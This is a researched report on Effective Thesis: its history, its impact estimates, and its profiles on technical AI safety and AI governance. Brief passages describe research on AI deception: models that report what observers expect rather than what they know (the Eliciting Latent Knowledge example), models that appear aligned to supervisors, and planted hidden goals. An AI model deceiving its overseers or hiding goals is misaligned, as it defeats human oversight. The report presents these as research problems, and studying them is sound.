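# Effective Thesis's research-direction pages and reading lists on AI safety and AI governance

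## From thesis topic lists to research directions and coaching, 2017–2022

Effective Thesis is a nonprofit that helps university students choose thesis topics that could improve the world. David Janku, a psychology graduate, founded it in mid-2017 with help from the Czech Association for Effective Altruism. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with limited resources. Its followers think some problems matter many times more than others, so they care a great deal about which problem a person works on. Many of them rank the risks of artificial intelligence near the top.

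Two of the research directions Effective Thesis recommends concern AI. Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems behave as their designers and users intend. AI governance is research on the laws, institutions, norms and policies that shape how people develop and use AI. Both are broad, so a student who picks one still has to find a specific question within it. One place to look is a research agenda, in which a researcher or organisation sets out the open questions it thinks most worth answering.

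The organisation introduces each direction on a web page it calls a profile. The AI profiles took their fullest form in 2023. In the five years before that, Janku and his colleagues kept changing their minds about whether a student choosing a topic needs a ready-made question, a general direction, or somebody to talk to.

### A website of ready-made topics

The idea came from Janku's own bachelor's degree. Janku (2018), in *How to choose a thesis topic that actually matters*, recalled classmates who were about to spend hundreds of hours on a thesis and settled for whatever topic was easiest to find. He also didn't want his own thesis to go straight into a drawer. So he asked organisations working on problems that effective altruists rank highly which questions they wanted answered but had no capacity to research. His team turned the replies into complete topics, each with a justification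 and a few sources to start from. Students could filter the topics by discipline and interest and choose one, and the organisation behind the question would advise them as they worked.

In *Effective Thesis project review*, Janku and Kulveit (2018) assessed the project after almost a year. Jan Kulveit, also of the Czech association, had first suggested steering research through thesis topics. Janku and Kulveit counted about 1,500 hours of work, a budget of £5,400 and 12 students, or roughly £450 per student. They expected each student to spend 200 to 300 hours on the thesis, so 1,500 hours of organising led to perhaps 2,400 to 3,600 hours of student research, a small return if the theses themselves were the point. A Google grant worth $10,000 a month in search advertising had not brought in a single student who wanted one of the topics.

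The two students who had finished had both worked on AI safety and were looking for jobs in the field. But both had also talked to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation from the same movement, and Janku and Kulveit did not try to estimate how much they themselves had contributed to the outcome.

By then they had decided to drop the topic list. The leading EA research organisations had too little time to propose many topics, so the list over-represented the interests of those who did respond, with wild animal suffering especially prominent. Many of the topics were interesting but too hard for a master's or even a doctoral thesis, and for many of them students would struggle to find a suitable adviser. More fundamentally, they doubted that students who had never written a dissertation and didn't know the field could choose well from a list.

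One commenter on the review, who had used a topic list when supervising economics dissertations at Essex and Exeter, thought it was too early to give up on such lists. The commenter argued that applied projects, such as a cost-effectiveness analysis or a reanalysis of old trial data, suit students, and that an organisation can ignore a weak result. This objection is somewhat persuasive for questions that come with a dataset, but it is harder to see what the equivalent would have been in the more theoretical parts of AI safety.

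### Coaching and general directions

One-to-one coaching replaced the list. A coach, usually a volunteer researcher from the EA community, looked at the student's interests, skills, course requirements, possible supervisors and career plans. The coach then suggested topics or directions and discussed them with the student in an online call of about an hour. A student who disliked the suggestions could explain why and get new ones. Coaches did not help with the writing, but Effective Thesis tried to introduce students to researchers already working on the same problem.

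Many more students came, and Effective Thesis received 111 applications in the first five months. About a third were very weak or came from people it could not help, another third came from people who stopped replying, and the remaining third came from people who used the advice and then gave Janku an interview about its effects. They rated its usefulness at 7.3 out of 10 on average and put its counterfactual impact, the part of the change in their plans that would not have happened without it, at about 50%. These scores are probably somewhat generous, because they came from people who had stuck with the process and were giving their ratings to its founder.

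Coaching helped students less than it could have, mainly because they did not get a specific enough topic from the coach. Janku nevertheless stopped promoting specific topics on the website and put up general high-impact directions for each discipline, because most students had gained something from a general direction and few had gained from a prescribed topic. He still believed that specific topics would do the most to raise the project's impact, but he did not know how to deliver them. The coaching may have needed a better design, coaching may have been the wrong tool, or the job may have been too difficult for anyone. The organisation returned to the problem in 2024 with a database of individual questions.

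In the meantime, Effective Thesis had the Agendas page, which Janku announced in the same update. Students who could not get a question from a coach could read lists there that researchers had written for one another. A later version, *Explore research agendas related to the topics we recommend*, has eight entries under AI governance and seven under technical AI safety. The governance entries include Allan Dafoe's agenda for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and a 2021 collection of ideas by Markus Anderljung and Alexis Carlier. The technical entries include two agendas from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, and the personal agendas of Paul Christiano, Stuart Armstrong and Vanessa Kosoy.

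People used the page. A commenter on the update called it "a really handy resource", and the EA Forum's *Research agendas, questions, and project lists* links to it. But the technical material has not aged well. Apart from a philosophy draft from November 2023, the technical entries with dates stop at 2019, before most of the research on large language models that a student would now want to join.

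In 2019 Effective Thesis received 173 applications. It could not help 92 of the applicants (or got very weak applications from them), 14 dropped out of contact, and about 67 used the advice. AI was the most common interest among the 79 applicants whose interests Janku knew. Sixteen wanted to work on technical AI safety and 13 on AI governance, compared with 15 on animal welfare and 12 on global priorities research, the study of which problems matter most. However, the best individual stories came mostly from the last two fields.

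The EA Infrastructure Fund's *Off-Cycle Grants 2020* (2020) included a $20,000 exit grant for Janku, because the fund had come to think that a network of volunteers might run Effective Thesis better than one full-time manager. The fund later changed course, and Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues (2021) announced $239,200 for a year of staff and other costs in *May-August 2021*. Michael Aird, who assessed the grant, called the work and impact to date "decent but not amazing", and thought the record reasonable for a project that had run on so little money.

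### Does a thesis topic steer a career?

The case for spending that money depends on what happens after graduation. In its *Impact Evaluation* (2021), Effective Thesis said it aimed to influence whole research careers through the choice of thesis topic. If researchers mostly stay near the topic they start with, an hour of advice to a 23-year-old could redirect decades of work. As evidence that researchers do this, Effective Thesis cited a paper about physicists.

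Jia, Wang and Szymanski (2017), in *Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution*, studied 14,715 scientists with at least 16 papers each in the journals of the American Physical Society between 1976 and 2009. Those journals label papers with subject codes, which fall under 67 main topics. For each scientist the three researchers turned the first eight papers into a vector, a list of numbers showing how much of the work fell under each topic. They did the same for the last eight papers and measured the change between the two:

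J = 1 − (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

Here g₁ is the early vector and g₂ is the late one. J is 0 for a scientist who worked on the same topics in the same proportions at both ends of their career, and 1 for a scientist who kept none of the early topics. The share of scientists falls exponentially as J rises. Most changed little, and very few switched to a completely different area.

So physicists' topics persist, but the paper can't show whether advice at the thesis stage changes careers. Anyone who left research early, or who moved into another field and published there, is wholly or partly missing from the data. The measurement starts with a scientist's first eight papers, which may come well after the thesis. Jia and colleagues also found that scientists prefer subjects they have worked on recently and tend not to return to older ones, so even within physics people drift away from where they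 began, usually in small steps.

The deeper problem is that two different explanations would produce the same curve. The first is that working on an early topic gives a researcher skills, contacts and a reputation that make the topic hard to leave, so an early push toward it lasts. The second is that people have stable tastes and talents, which lead them to both their early and later topics. If the second is right, a student whom a coach persuades to work on AI governance will probably return to whatever they would have done anyway. Persistence could even count against the project, if interests are already so fixed at the thesis stage that a phone call rarely changes them.

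Telling these apart would require following a comparison group for several years, such as applicants who missed out on coaching only because no coach was free. Effective Thesis instead asked students how likely they would have been to make the same change without its help. Their answers are useful, but people are not very good at judging what they would otherwise have done.

Effective Thesis's practical advice was more cautious than its theory. It told undergraduates and master's students who wanted research careers to put their skills and a great supervisor ahead of a pressing topic, since they could probably switch topics when they chose a PhD. It judged the lock-in to be stronger in economics, psychology and engineering, and weaker in philosophy and the life sciences. If that is right, the choice of PhD topic is the one to influence, yet 42% of applicants in 2019 were master's students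 and 27% were undergraduates. Janku had noticed this mismatch, and in the 2019 report he suggested concentrating on PhD choices, while pointing out that some students make them in the last year of an earlier degree.

The follow-up data from 2021 are sparse. Among applicants who had said they wanted to become researchers and were more than a year past their deadline, 33% were still on track for a research career and 40% were not; Effective Thesis could not tell for the rest. A thesis topic can have little effect on later research if the student doesn't go into research. About 100 people received the long-term feedback form and 15 returned it. Of the 12 who answered the relevant question, 4 gave Effective Thesis more than half the credit for a change in their career path, which is encouraging but a very small number.

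### Counting the high-impact cases

Effective Thesis had 294 applicants for coaching in the year to June 2022, up from 174 the year before. In 2022 it also tried to measure its effect by surveying 549 people who had used its services, of whom 97 replied. Staff used the replies, personal contacts and lists of prize-winners and fellows to pick out 15 new "high-impact cases", their label for students whose research or career they believed the organisation had substantially improved.

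Students who had been coached reported more value from new contacts and career advice than from refining or choosing a topic. The staff called this surprising, and it fits somewhat poorly with the project's theory, which is about topics. It does not refute the theory, since 8 of the 15 new cases mentioned a changed research direction or help in finding a topic. Just as many mentioned internships, jobs and other research opportunities.

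The newer services had a mixed first year. Effective Thesis opened a database of recommended supervisors in October 2021. Of the 25 users who answered the survey, 2 had found someone through it, and only one of those was a PhD supervisor. Organisers of research training programmes found it more useful, and reported finding 5% to 30% of the mentors they needed there. A separate database listed 53 sources of funding for students. Its most-clicked funders identified at least 7 applicants who had heard of them through Effective Thesis, and 3 of the 7 received funding.

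Then came the estimate. Nine of the people who applied during the year had already become short-term cases, meaning that the help had an immediate effect such as a new research focus, a mentor or a grant. All nine had turned up through the feedback form. But the form goes out only when a student's thesis is due, which had happened for about a third of the year's students, and only about a fifth of the more engaged users had filled it in. So the staff multiplied by five for the people who had not replied and by three for the people who had not yet had the chance:

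9 × 5 × 3 = 135 short-term cases

To estimate how many short-term effects would last, they checked 36 earlier ones and found that 19 (53%) had become long-term, meaning they were still visible in the person's path about a year after the help. At that rate, 135 short-term cases would lead to 71 long-term cases. Spending was about $160,000, so each short-term case cost roughly $1,200 and each long-term case roughly $2,250.

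The multiplication by five is hard to believe because it requires people who ignored the survey to be as likely to be high-impact cases as people who answered it. A year earlier, after getting 44 replies to about 104 forms, Effective Thesis had instead guessed that there was "little impact hidden in the non-responding cases". The total also looks too big. The staff expected most of their impact to come from a small number of people, but 135 would be 46% of everyone who applied for coaching that year. Only 24% of coached students had got as far as an introduction to an expert.

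The result depends heavily on this assumption. The table holds the rest of the estimate constant, including the tripling for students who had not finished.

| Chance that a person who did not reply was a high-impact case | Short-term cases | Long-term cases | Cost per short-term case | Cost per long-term case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as for those who replied (the 2022 estimate) | 135 | 71 | $1,200 | $2,250 |
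| Half as high | 81 | 43 | $2,000 | $3,700 |
| Zero (close to the 2021 assumption) | 27 | 14 | $5,900 | $11,200 |

The true figure is probably closer to the bottom row than the top. Even $11,200 would be a good price for moving a capable researcher onto an important problem for several years, provided the researcher really did move and Effective Thesis was the cause.

The 53% rate is also flawed. Of the 36 earlier effects, 31 were short-term cases from previous reports, and 15 of those had lasted. The staff then added 5 long-term cases that they had never recorded as short-term ones. Adding them can only raise the rate, since the staff learned of these cases because they had lasted, and unrecorded cases that didn't last were never counted. (The staff also counted 19 lasting cases, although 15 and 5 make 20.) Using only the 31 recorded cases gives a rate of 48% and lowers the estimate from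 71 long-term cases to 65, which is a small difference. The bigger problem is that the staff based the rate on people they knew and could trace, then applied it to 126 people whom nobody had identified.

The staff described the 135 as "perhaps still a bit inflated" and left readers to decide how much to discount it. They also admitted that they mainly served the EA community, with around 60% of users already considerably engaged in it. Janku had argued in the 2019 report that such people can often get similar advice from their own circles. Newcomers ought to gain more, but they were hard to keep. In the 2021 evaluation, 47% of the applicants who had never heard of effective altruism dropped out before the first call, and none of them made the list of best cases.

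The staff replied to the doubts that Effective Thesis cannot trace its impact on people who read the website and never get in touch. The site had 18,723 new visitors that year, about a quarter of whom stayed for more than a minute, and the staff knew of a few who had acted on what they read. Karolina Sarek, for example, discovered Charity Science Health through the site and later co-founded Charity Entrepreneurship. This is the most important point for the AI pages, since the great majority of visitors never apply for anything. But nobody can tell from a few anecdotes how large the effect is. The staff went on to treat their cost figures as an upper bound because of these untraced readers, which is justified only if the figure of 135 is sound.

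### Students who came for AI

AI made up a smaller share of the successes than of the applicants. In the 2021 list of 36 best cases, 14% were in AI governance or policy, compared with 10% of the 2020 applicants, and another 3% were labelled "AI safety/governance", compared with 13% of the applicants. With so few cases the gap could be chance, and the labels overlap, so the individual stories are more informative.

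One is about a mathematics student who applied in 2018 for help with his master's thesis. He already planned to work on AI alignment, the part of technical AI safety concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, but nobody at his university could supervise it. Effective Thesis connected him with a coach, who became his supervisor. He wrote the thesis he had planned, co-authored a paper on alignment with the coach's guidance, and later applied for PhD programmes in AI safety.

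The 2022 report describes a master's student in mathematical logic and computer science who was also interested in alignment before the coaching began. The student credited Effective Thesis with having "encouraged [them] to pursue AI alignment" by showing them a supportive community. At the coach's suggestion, they applied to the PIBBSS fellowship, a research programme in the field, and were accepted. They rated the career advice 10 out of 10 and estimated an 80% chance that they would not have found the same value elsewhere.

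Neither student needed help choosing a subject. One lacked a supervisor, and the other lacked encouragement and a tip about a fellowship, which fits the survey finding about contacts and career advice. Among the AI-related cases, the clearest change of direction was away from AI. A pure mathematics graduate from Sydney who applied in 2019 read the AI safety material that Effective Thesis gave her, tried the work, and found global priorities research much more exciting. She moved into economics to pursue it, and estimated that without Effective Thesis there was about an 80% chance she would have stayed in pure mathematics.

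## The technical AI safety pages of early 2023

Readers who never applied for coaching received only the profiles. Effective Thesis' *How we write our profiles and advice* explains that the staff started from the priorities of organisations that they thought had a "prioritisation mindset", which means weighing how neglected a problem is and how much progress seems possible, as well as how severe it is. Their eight examples include 80,000 Hours, the funder Open Philanthropy and the Future of Humanity Institute. They therefore recommended anti-ageing research but not cancer research, because so many people already work on cancer.

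The staff looked for questions and readings in the agendas of these organisations and of more specialised ones, and in reports by individual researchers in the EA community. Reviewers could suggest more. An expert wrote or reviewed every profile. The staff chose reviewers for their expertise, experience and publications, and for signs of a prioritisation mindset.

Newcomers to AI safety can't easily tell a serious agenda from an eccentric one, so this vetting helped them a lot. But the staff applied the same test to their sources and their reviewers, which favours one community's view of what matters. Such reviewers would probably catch a bad question about alignment but were unlikely to object that alignment is the wrong thing to work on.

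Effective Thesis also warned readers that most of the questions would need narrowing for a thesis, and that some might have become less neglected since the last update. Within about a year, some of the AI questions had become less neglected.

### The profile on human-aligned AI

Tomáš Gavenčiak, a Czech computer scientist, wrote the original version of Effective Thesis' page *Human-aligned artificial intelligence*. Jan Kirchner, Neel Nanda, Rohin Shah, Martin Soto and Dan Hendrycks gave feedback on parts of it, and Effective Thesis last updated it on 24 January 2023. No earlier version seems to remain on the organisation's sites. The old site's *Recommended Research Directions* has an AI safety heading but no profile text, so it is unclear how much of the 2023 wording is Gavenčiak's.

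The pages recommend a lot of their reviewers' own work, including an agenda, a course and a newsletter by Hendrycks, a newsletter and career advice by Shah, and an overview of the field by Nanda. These are all reasonable recommendations, and overlap was hard to avoid in such a small field, but the reviewers were not independent judges of the list.

The profile makes suggestions for four groups of disciplines. Computer science students get the most famous agendas, including *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, in which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu ask how to make an AI system report what it knows when people can't check the answer. Their example is a system that guards a diamond and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief might tamper with the camera so that people watching the video still see the diamond, even though the system could have worked out that it is gone.

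The developers could train a "reporter" to answer questions about the diamond by rewarding answers that human labellers think are right. This could produce a reporter that translates the system's knowledge into answers, or one that predicts what a person watching the video would say. Both would score perfectly in training, because they disagree only when the person is wrong, and nobody has correct labels for those cases. The agenda's aim is to find a training method that reliably produces the first kind of reporter.

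*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) covers a wider set of problems. It introduces the idea of "prepotent" AI, technology that would transform the world at least as much as humanity has and that humans could not stop once it was deployed. It then examines 29 existing research directions for their potential to make human extinction less likely. Some of these involve interactions among many people and many AI systems, which *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* does not cover.

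*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, is closer to ordinary machine learning. It covers robustness to unusual or hostile inputs, monitoring models for faults and hidden behaviour, alignment, and using machine learning to reduce wider hazards such as cyberattacks. Many of these problems already have datasets, so a student with an ordinary supervisor could start on them.

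Effective Thesis also suggested AI safety via debate, a proposal from Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at OpenAI. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human picks the winner. The human might recognise a flaw in an argument once the opponent points it out, even if they couldn't have found it alone. In a mathematical model of debate, a judge limited to quick checks can confirm a single debater's answers to problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is much larger. Whether this carries over to people depends on whether true claims are easier to defend than false ones in front of a tired and biased human judge.

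The mathematics suggestions are more abstract. Embedded agency, which Abram Demski presents in an illustrated series, is the problem of how an agent can reason about a world that contains it. A real AI system is part of the world, is smaller than the world it has to model, and can change its own workings, whereas standard theory puts the agent outside its environment, like a player holding a game controller.

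Logical induction, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is about how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. The traders are efficient computer programs, and the standard for the prices is that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

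Value learning means inferring what people want from what they do. This is hard mainly because behaviour depends on both a person's goals and how well they pursue them. Someone who perfectly maximises a reward R acts exactly like someone who perfectly minimises −R, so observing their behaviour can't distinguish them. Researchers therefore have to add assumptions about human rationality, and psychology could supply some of these.

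For philosophers, Effective Thesis quoted the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, on how to build moral uncertainty into an AI system's decisions. One natural method is to score each action by adding up its value under each moral theory, weighted by the probability that the theory is correct:

score(A) = p₁V₁(A) + p₂V₂(A) + …

This requires a common unit for V₁ and V₂, and it is very unclear how to compare a utilitarian's units of welfare with a Kantian's broken promises. Decision theory, which the researcher Richard Ngo suggested, also has a practical side, since two copies of one AI system may have to choose separately whether to cooperate. Under causal decision theory, each copy should betray the other if that gives it a better outcome whatever the other does, because its choice can't affect the other copy's. Under evidential decision theory, it should cooperate,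 because the other copy will almost certainly make the same choice.

The psychology suggestions are the easiest to turn into a thesis. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Amanda Askell argue that training AI on human judgments requires knowing when those judgments are reliable. They propose testing debate with people in every role, including the roles that AI systems would later fill. A psychology student could recruit participants, assign some to argue for false answers, and measure how often the judges are fooled. A mathematics student who picks logical induction would need months of reading and probably wouldn't find a supervisor in the department. Janku and Kulveit noticed the same problem with the original topic list in 2018.

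The introductory readings ranged from a Vox article for the general public to *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, a paper by Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann. Effective Thesis also listed two online courses, Ngo's AGI Safety Fundamentals and Hendrycks's ML Safety Course, and 14 fellowships, internships and other programmes. It did not suggest an order for the readings, so a beginner would probably do best to start with one of the courses.

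### Neel Nanda's page on mechanistic interpretability

On 21 February 2023 Effective Thesis published a more specialised profile, *Mechanistic interpretability*, which Nanda wrote. He had worked at Anthropic with Chris Olah, a founder of the field, and was by then doing independent research and producing material for newcomers, as he told the podcast AXRP (2023) that month.

Mechanistic interpretability is reverse-engineering a neural network to find the algorithms it has learned. A model that looks aligned may have the intended goals, or it may have learned to show its supervisors what they want to see. Nanda argues that researchers need to look inside the model because its behaviour can be identical in both cases.

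He divided the work into five areas and gave an example of each. Students could study toy language models with as little as one layer, as Anthropic did in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. That work found "induction heads", components that predict B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. Students could also look for circuits, the parts of a network that do particular jobs, in real language models. A third area was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. His example was Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition*. A fourth was reverse-engineering networks that solve simple algorithmic problems, which Nanda had done himself for modular addition. The last was image models. In *Curve Circuits*, an OpenAI team understood a set of curve-detecting neurons well enough to write replacements by hand.

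As an example for real language models, Nanda cited a "25 head circuit" that he said Redwood Research had found in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. His count was off by one, as *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reported 26 attention heads in seven classes. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which move information between words. Given a sentence that opens with Mary and John going to a store and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". Some heads in the circuit detect that "John" appears twice, others stop later heads from attending to "John", and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

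Nanda also left out two limits that matter more than the miscount. When Wang and colleagues disabled the name mover heads, backup heads took over their function, so disabling a component can badly understate its importance. The circuit also failed the hardest of their tests for completeness. Researchers still use the task as a benchmark, for instance in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), but the answer is now widely available online, so an AI agent that appears to discover the circuit may be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a fairly good description of the circuit by GPT-5, which wrongly credited it to Anthropic.

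### From an area to a thesis question

Modular addition is a good test of how far one of these areas could take a student towards a thesis. It wraps around like a clock, so 100 plus 50 modulo 113 is 37, the remainder when 150 is divided by 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got the training pairs right but failed on the others. After around 10,000 passes through the data, it quite suddenly got nearly all of the others right too, a delayed jump that researchers call "grokking".

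The network had learned to turn addition into rotation. It represents each number as an angle at a handful of frequencies, w = 2πk/113, and combines the angles with the school identities for the sine and cosine of a sum. It then gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

where k takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 and the αₖ are weights. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. A single frequency would leave the network open to near misses. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, almost as good as the correct one. But at k = 35 the same wrong answer gets −0.99. With equal weights, the five cosines add up to 5 for the right answer and only about 1.4 for the wrong one.

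The evidence for this is unusually strong. The formula explains 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any of the five frequencies made performance much worse, while removing everything else cut the error measure by 70%. Nanda and colleagues also used the formula to trace the rotation circuit through training, and found that it grew gradually from about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as the network shed what it had memorised.

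A student could turn this into a thesis question by keeping the method and changing one thing. *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which Nanda wrote in 2022–23 and recommended on the page, offers many options. For beginners, *Interpreting Algorithmic Problems*, an online table of those problems, includes modular subtraction and a simpler type of network. A harder problem is to repeat the analysis with a different activation function, the rule that sets how strongly each neuron responds.

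In subtraction, for example, the order of the numbers matters, unlike in addition, so the network has to treat its two inputs differently. The thesis question could be: "Does a one-layer transformer that learns subtraction modulo 113 use the same rotation algorithm as one that learns addition, and where does it negate the second number?" If the algorithm is the same, the scores should follow cos(wₖ(a − b − c)).

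For a positive result, the student would need to show that that formula fits well, that removing its frequencies ruins performance, and that removing the others does little harm, across several training runs with different random starts. A clear failure of the prediction would also count as a result, especially if the student could show what the network does instead. Finding wave patterns in the weights would not be enough, since they can appear even when the network doesn't use them to compute its answer. Nanda guessed that beginner problems would take a few days to two weeks, so a master's student would probably need to compare several operations or network designs to fill a thesis.

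Other researchers soon published work on these problems. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) came out in the same month as Nanda's page and extended the analysis to other mathematical groups. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) covered subtraction and multiplication, and found that the pattern in the weights that best tracks learning differs between addition and multiplication. In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024), grokking became weaker as the number of inputs rose from two to five.

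The follow-up work also reached different conclusions about what networks learn. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that different training settings produce different mechanisms. It also describes findings that one kind of simple network uses every available frequency, which would be 56 for arithmetic modulo 113, while transformers use far fewer. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) called the problem "canonical". Nanda's paper had already become course material by 2024, when Balcells replicated it in *Grokking Modular Addition* as an optional part of ARENA, a training course in AI safety engineering. Replicating the paper is still a great way to learn the techniques, but a student who wants to publish now needs a much narrower question than the page suggests.

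### How the pages aged

Some entries are out of date. The Future of Humanity Institute, which had shaped the profiles and was on the list of research groups, closed on 16 April 2024 after Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen its hiring and fundraising. The profile directs students to Sam Bowman's group at New York University, but *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists Bowman as leading alignment evaluations at Anthropic. Other entries are still current. Gavenčiak's later posts include a call for applications to the 2026 Human-Aligned AI Summer School, one of the 14 programmes.

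The description of AI has aged worst. In January 2023, Effective Thesis gave college-level maths problems as an example of what AI could solve, and treated writing code as a surprising ability for a language model. Models in late 2026 prove conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades, and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. This does not weaken the case for safety research, but it makes the page a poor guide for students judging which experiments are possible.

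Nanda's list of problems went out of date almost as fast. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published its own project ideas in 2024, partly because many of his no longer reflected the frontier. In July 2024 Nanda added a note saying he no longer recommended the list. As an example of what it lacked, he gave sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating the features that superposition mixes together. By September 2025 he was warning newcomers that small improvements to sparse autoencoders were the tail end of a fad. A topic he had missed in early 2023 had become exciting and then overworked in under three years, less time than most PhDs take.

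The obvious replacement for Nanda's list is *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Its co-authors include Nanda and Stephen Casper, whom Effective Thesis had put in touch with researchers during his undergraduate thesis. Nanda's list was mostly organised by what to study, such as a toy model, an image model or a circuit. *Open Problems* instead covers the weaknesses of the methods, what the methods are for, and the social and policy problems around them. It is a better guide to the field but a worse starting point for beginners, because it lacks Nanda's difficulty grades and time estimates. A student guide from Durham AI Safety points to the 2025 review, while the answer to *What master's thesis could I write about AI safety?*, on a public FAQ site, still gives the 2023 profile and Nanda's list.

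Nanda's view of the field changed more than the lists did. By September 2025 he thought that completely reverse-engineering a large model was basically doomed, because models seem to combine some understandable structure with a great many minor rules of thumb. He now preferred work with a practical use, such as planting a hidden goal in a model and testing whether researchers can find it, using AI agents to do interpretability, and studying models that reason at length before answering. He thought researchers were neglecting these reasoning models, although all the leading models worked this way by then and many existing methods would need a major rethink. Students can learn from Nanda's 2023 page how to reverse-engineer a small network, but they will need other sources for research questions about hidden goals in large ones.

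## The AI governance page of November 2023

The two technical profiles had nothing for students of law, history, economics or political science. Those students could turn to Effective Thesis' *Governance of artificial intelligence*, which has suggestions for nine groups of disciplines. Its last update is dated "8/11/2023". This must mean 8 November, not 11 August, because the text refers to the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed at a summit in England a week earlier.

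The page has no named author. Effective Thesis thanked Rick Korzekwa, Jenny Xiao and Lennart Heim for feedback on "the previous version". It required an expert to write or review every profile, and feedback on an older text may have met this requirement. But the passages on the Declaration and on a US executive order of 30 October were less than ten days old, so the three reviewers had almost certainly not seen them. It is unclear who wrote the new text, how much of the old text survives, or whether any expert checked the result. Small errors suggest that nobody read it very closely. Allan Dafoe, who wrote the page's most prominent agenda, is misspelled "Alan" in several places, and one list of organisations includes the AI Objectives Institute twice.

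### The concepts

Effective Thesis began the page with the ideas a newcomer needs to follow the literature. The "AI triad" is the three inputs to AI: data, computing power ("compute") and algorithms. Governance researchers focus most on compute. The usual reason, which Anderljung and Carlier (2021) gave in *Some AI Governance Research Ideas*, is that governments can track chips more easily than talent or ideas, because chips take up space, use energy and come from very few suppliers.

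There are two ways to define "frontier AI". One is by capability, such as how well a system does on tests or how many jobs it can do as well as people. The other is by the resources that went into training it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the second approach and focused on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, and a common rule of thumb for language models is

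training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of words in its training text. A model with a trillion parameters would pass 10²⁶ after about 17 trillion tokens. This definition's great advantage is that a developer can calculate the number before training starts, when there is no model to test.

The page also covers types of risk. Misuse is harm that somebody intends, such as a cyberattack. Misalignment is the main subject of the technical profiles. Structural risks come from the social, political and economic forces around the technology. For example, two companies may both skip safety tests because each fears the other will release its product first. Solving the technical problem of alignment would not remove that pressure, and this is a large part of the case for studying governance separately.

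Governments can restrict chips or license large models before training, require audits during training, and control access or monitor use after release. Companies can also regulate themselves, and countries can make agreements with each other. Such agreements could cover developers that no single country controls, but they are much harder to reach. A student can narrow a topic considerably by choosing one risk, one point of intervention and one level of coordination.

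### Twelve agendas

The questions come mainly from twelve agendas. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) divides the field into three parts and explains them by analogy with planning a city. It compares the technical landscape to the price and strength of steel, AI politics to the conflicts between developers, residents and businesses, and ideal governance to the master plan. Dafoe thought ideal governance was the least developed of the three.

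Dafoe warned that his agenda could feel like a "firehose" and that getting up to speed could take several months. He left the questions unranked because he thought researchers should specialise according to their strengths and interests. His advice on tractability is the most useful part for a student. A question is more likely to be tractable if the researcher can describe a well-defined strategy for answering it, study it in isolation, or reduce it to questions of fact.

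Most of his questions fail this test as written, but some nearly pass. For instance, he asked whether a smaller lead always makes a technology race more dangerous, and cited an economic model in which competition is most intense when the competitors are far apart. An economics student could work out which assumptions produce the different answers.

Anderljung and Carlier collected 18 ideas from people at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and these are much closer to thesis topics. Each has a named author, and many come with sources or methods. Toby Shevlane suggested interviewing the organisers of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, about why they had required papers to discuss their broader impact and then relaxed the rule. Jeffrey Ding proposed studying military accidents in which the software worked. In 1988, for example, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290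 people. Its combat system performed flawlessly, but the crew had to call up key information on smaller screens during a crisis. In their introductory post, Anderljung and Carlier said that some ideas would take a few months and others a whole PhD, and offered to help people find mentors.

Effective Thesis cut much of this practical detail. For computer science students, it quoted Anderljung's case for governing compute, followed by the question "Should governments set up such funds?" It left out the passage explaining the funds, so readers can't tell that he meant public schemes to give academics and other researchers access to computing power. It also left out his best objection, that governments could instead give researchers money and let them decide what to buy. A student could turn that objection into a thesis by asking whether academics do different research when they are given compute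 rather than cash.

The Legal Priorities Project's research agenda, which Winter, Schuett and Martínez wrote with several colleagues, begins by arguing for choosing legal research topics by their importance. Besides AI, it covers synthetic biology, institutional design, space governance and animal law. One of its questions is whether the law should restrict dangerous scientific knowledge, and how far constitutional law would allow this. A student could turn this question into a law thesis by choosing one country's constitution and one kind of information, such as the trained parameters of an AI model.

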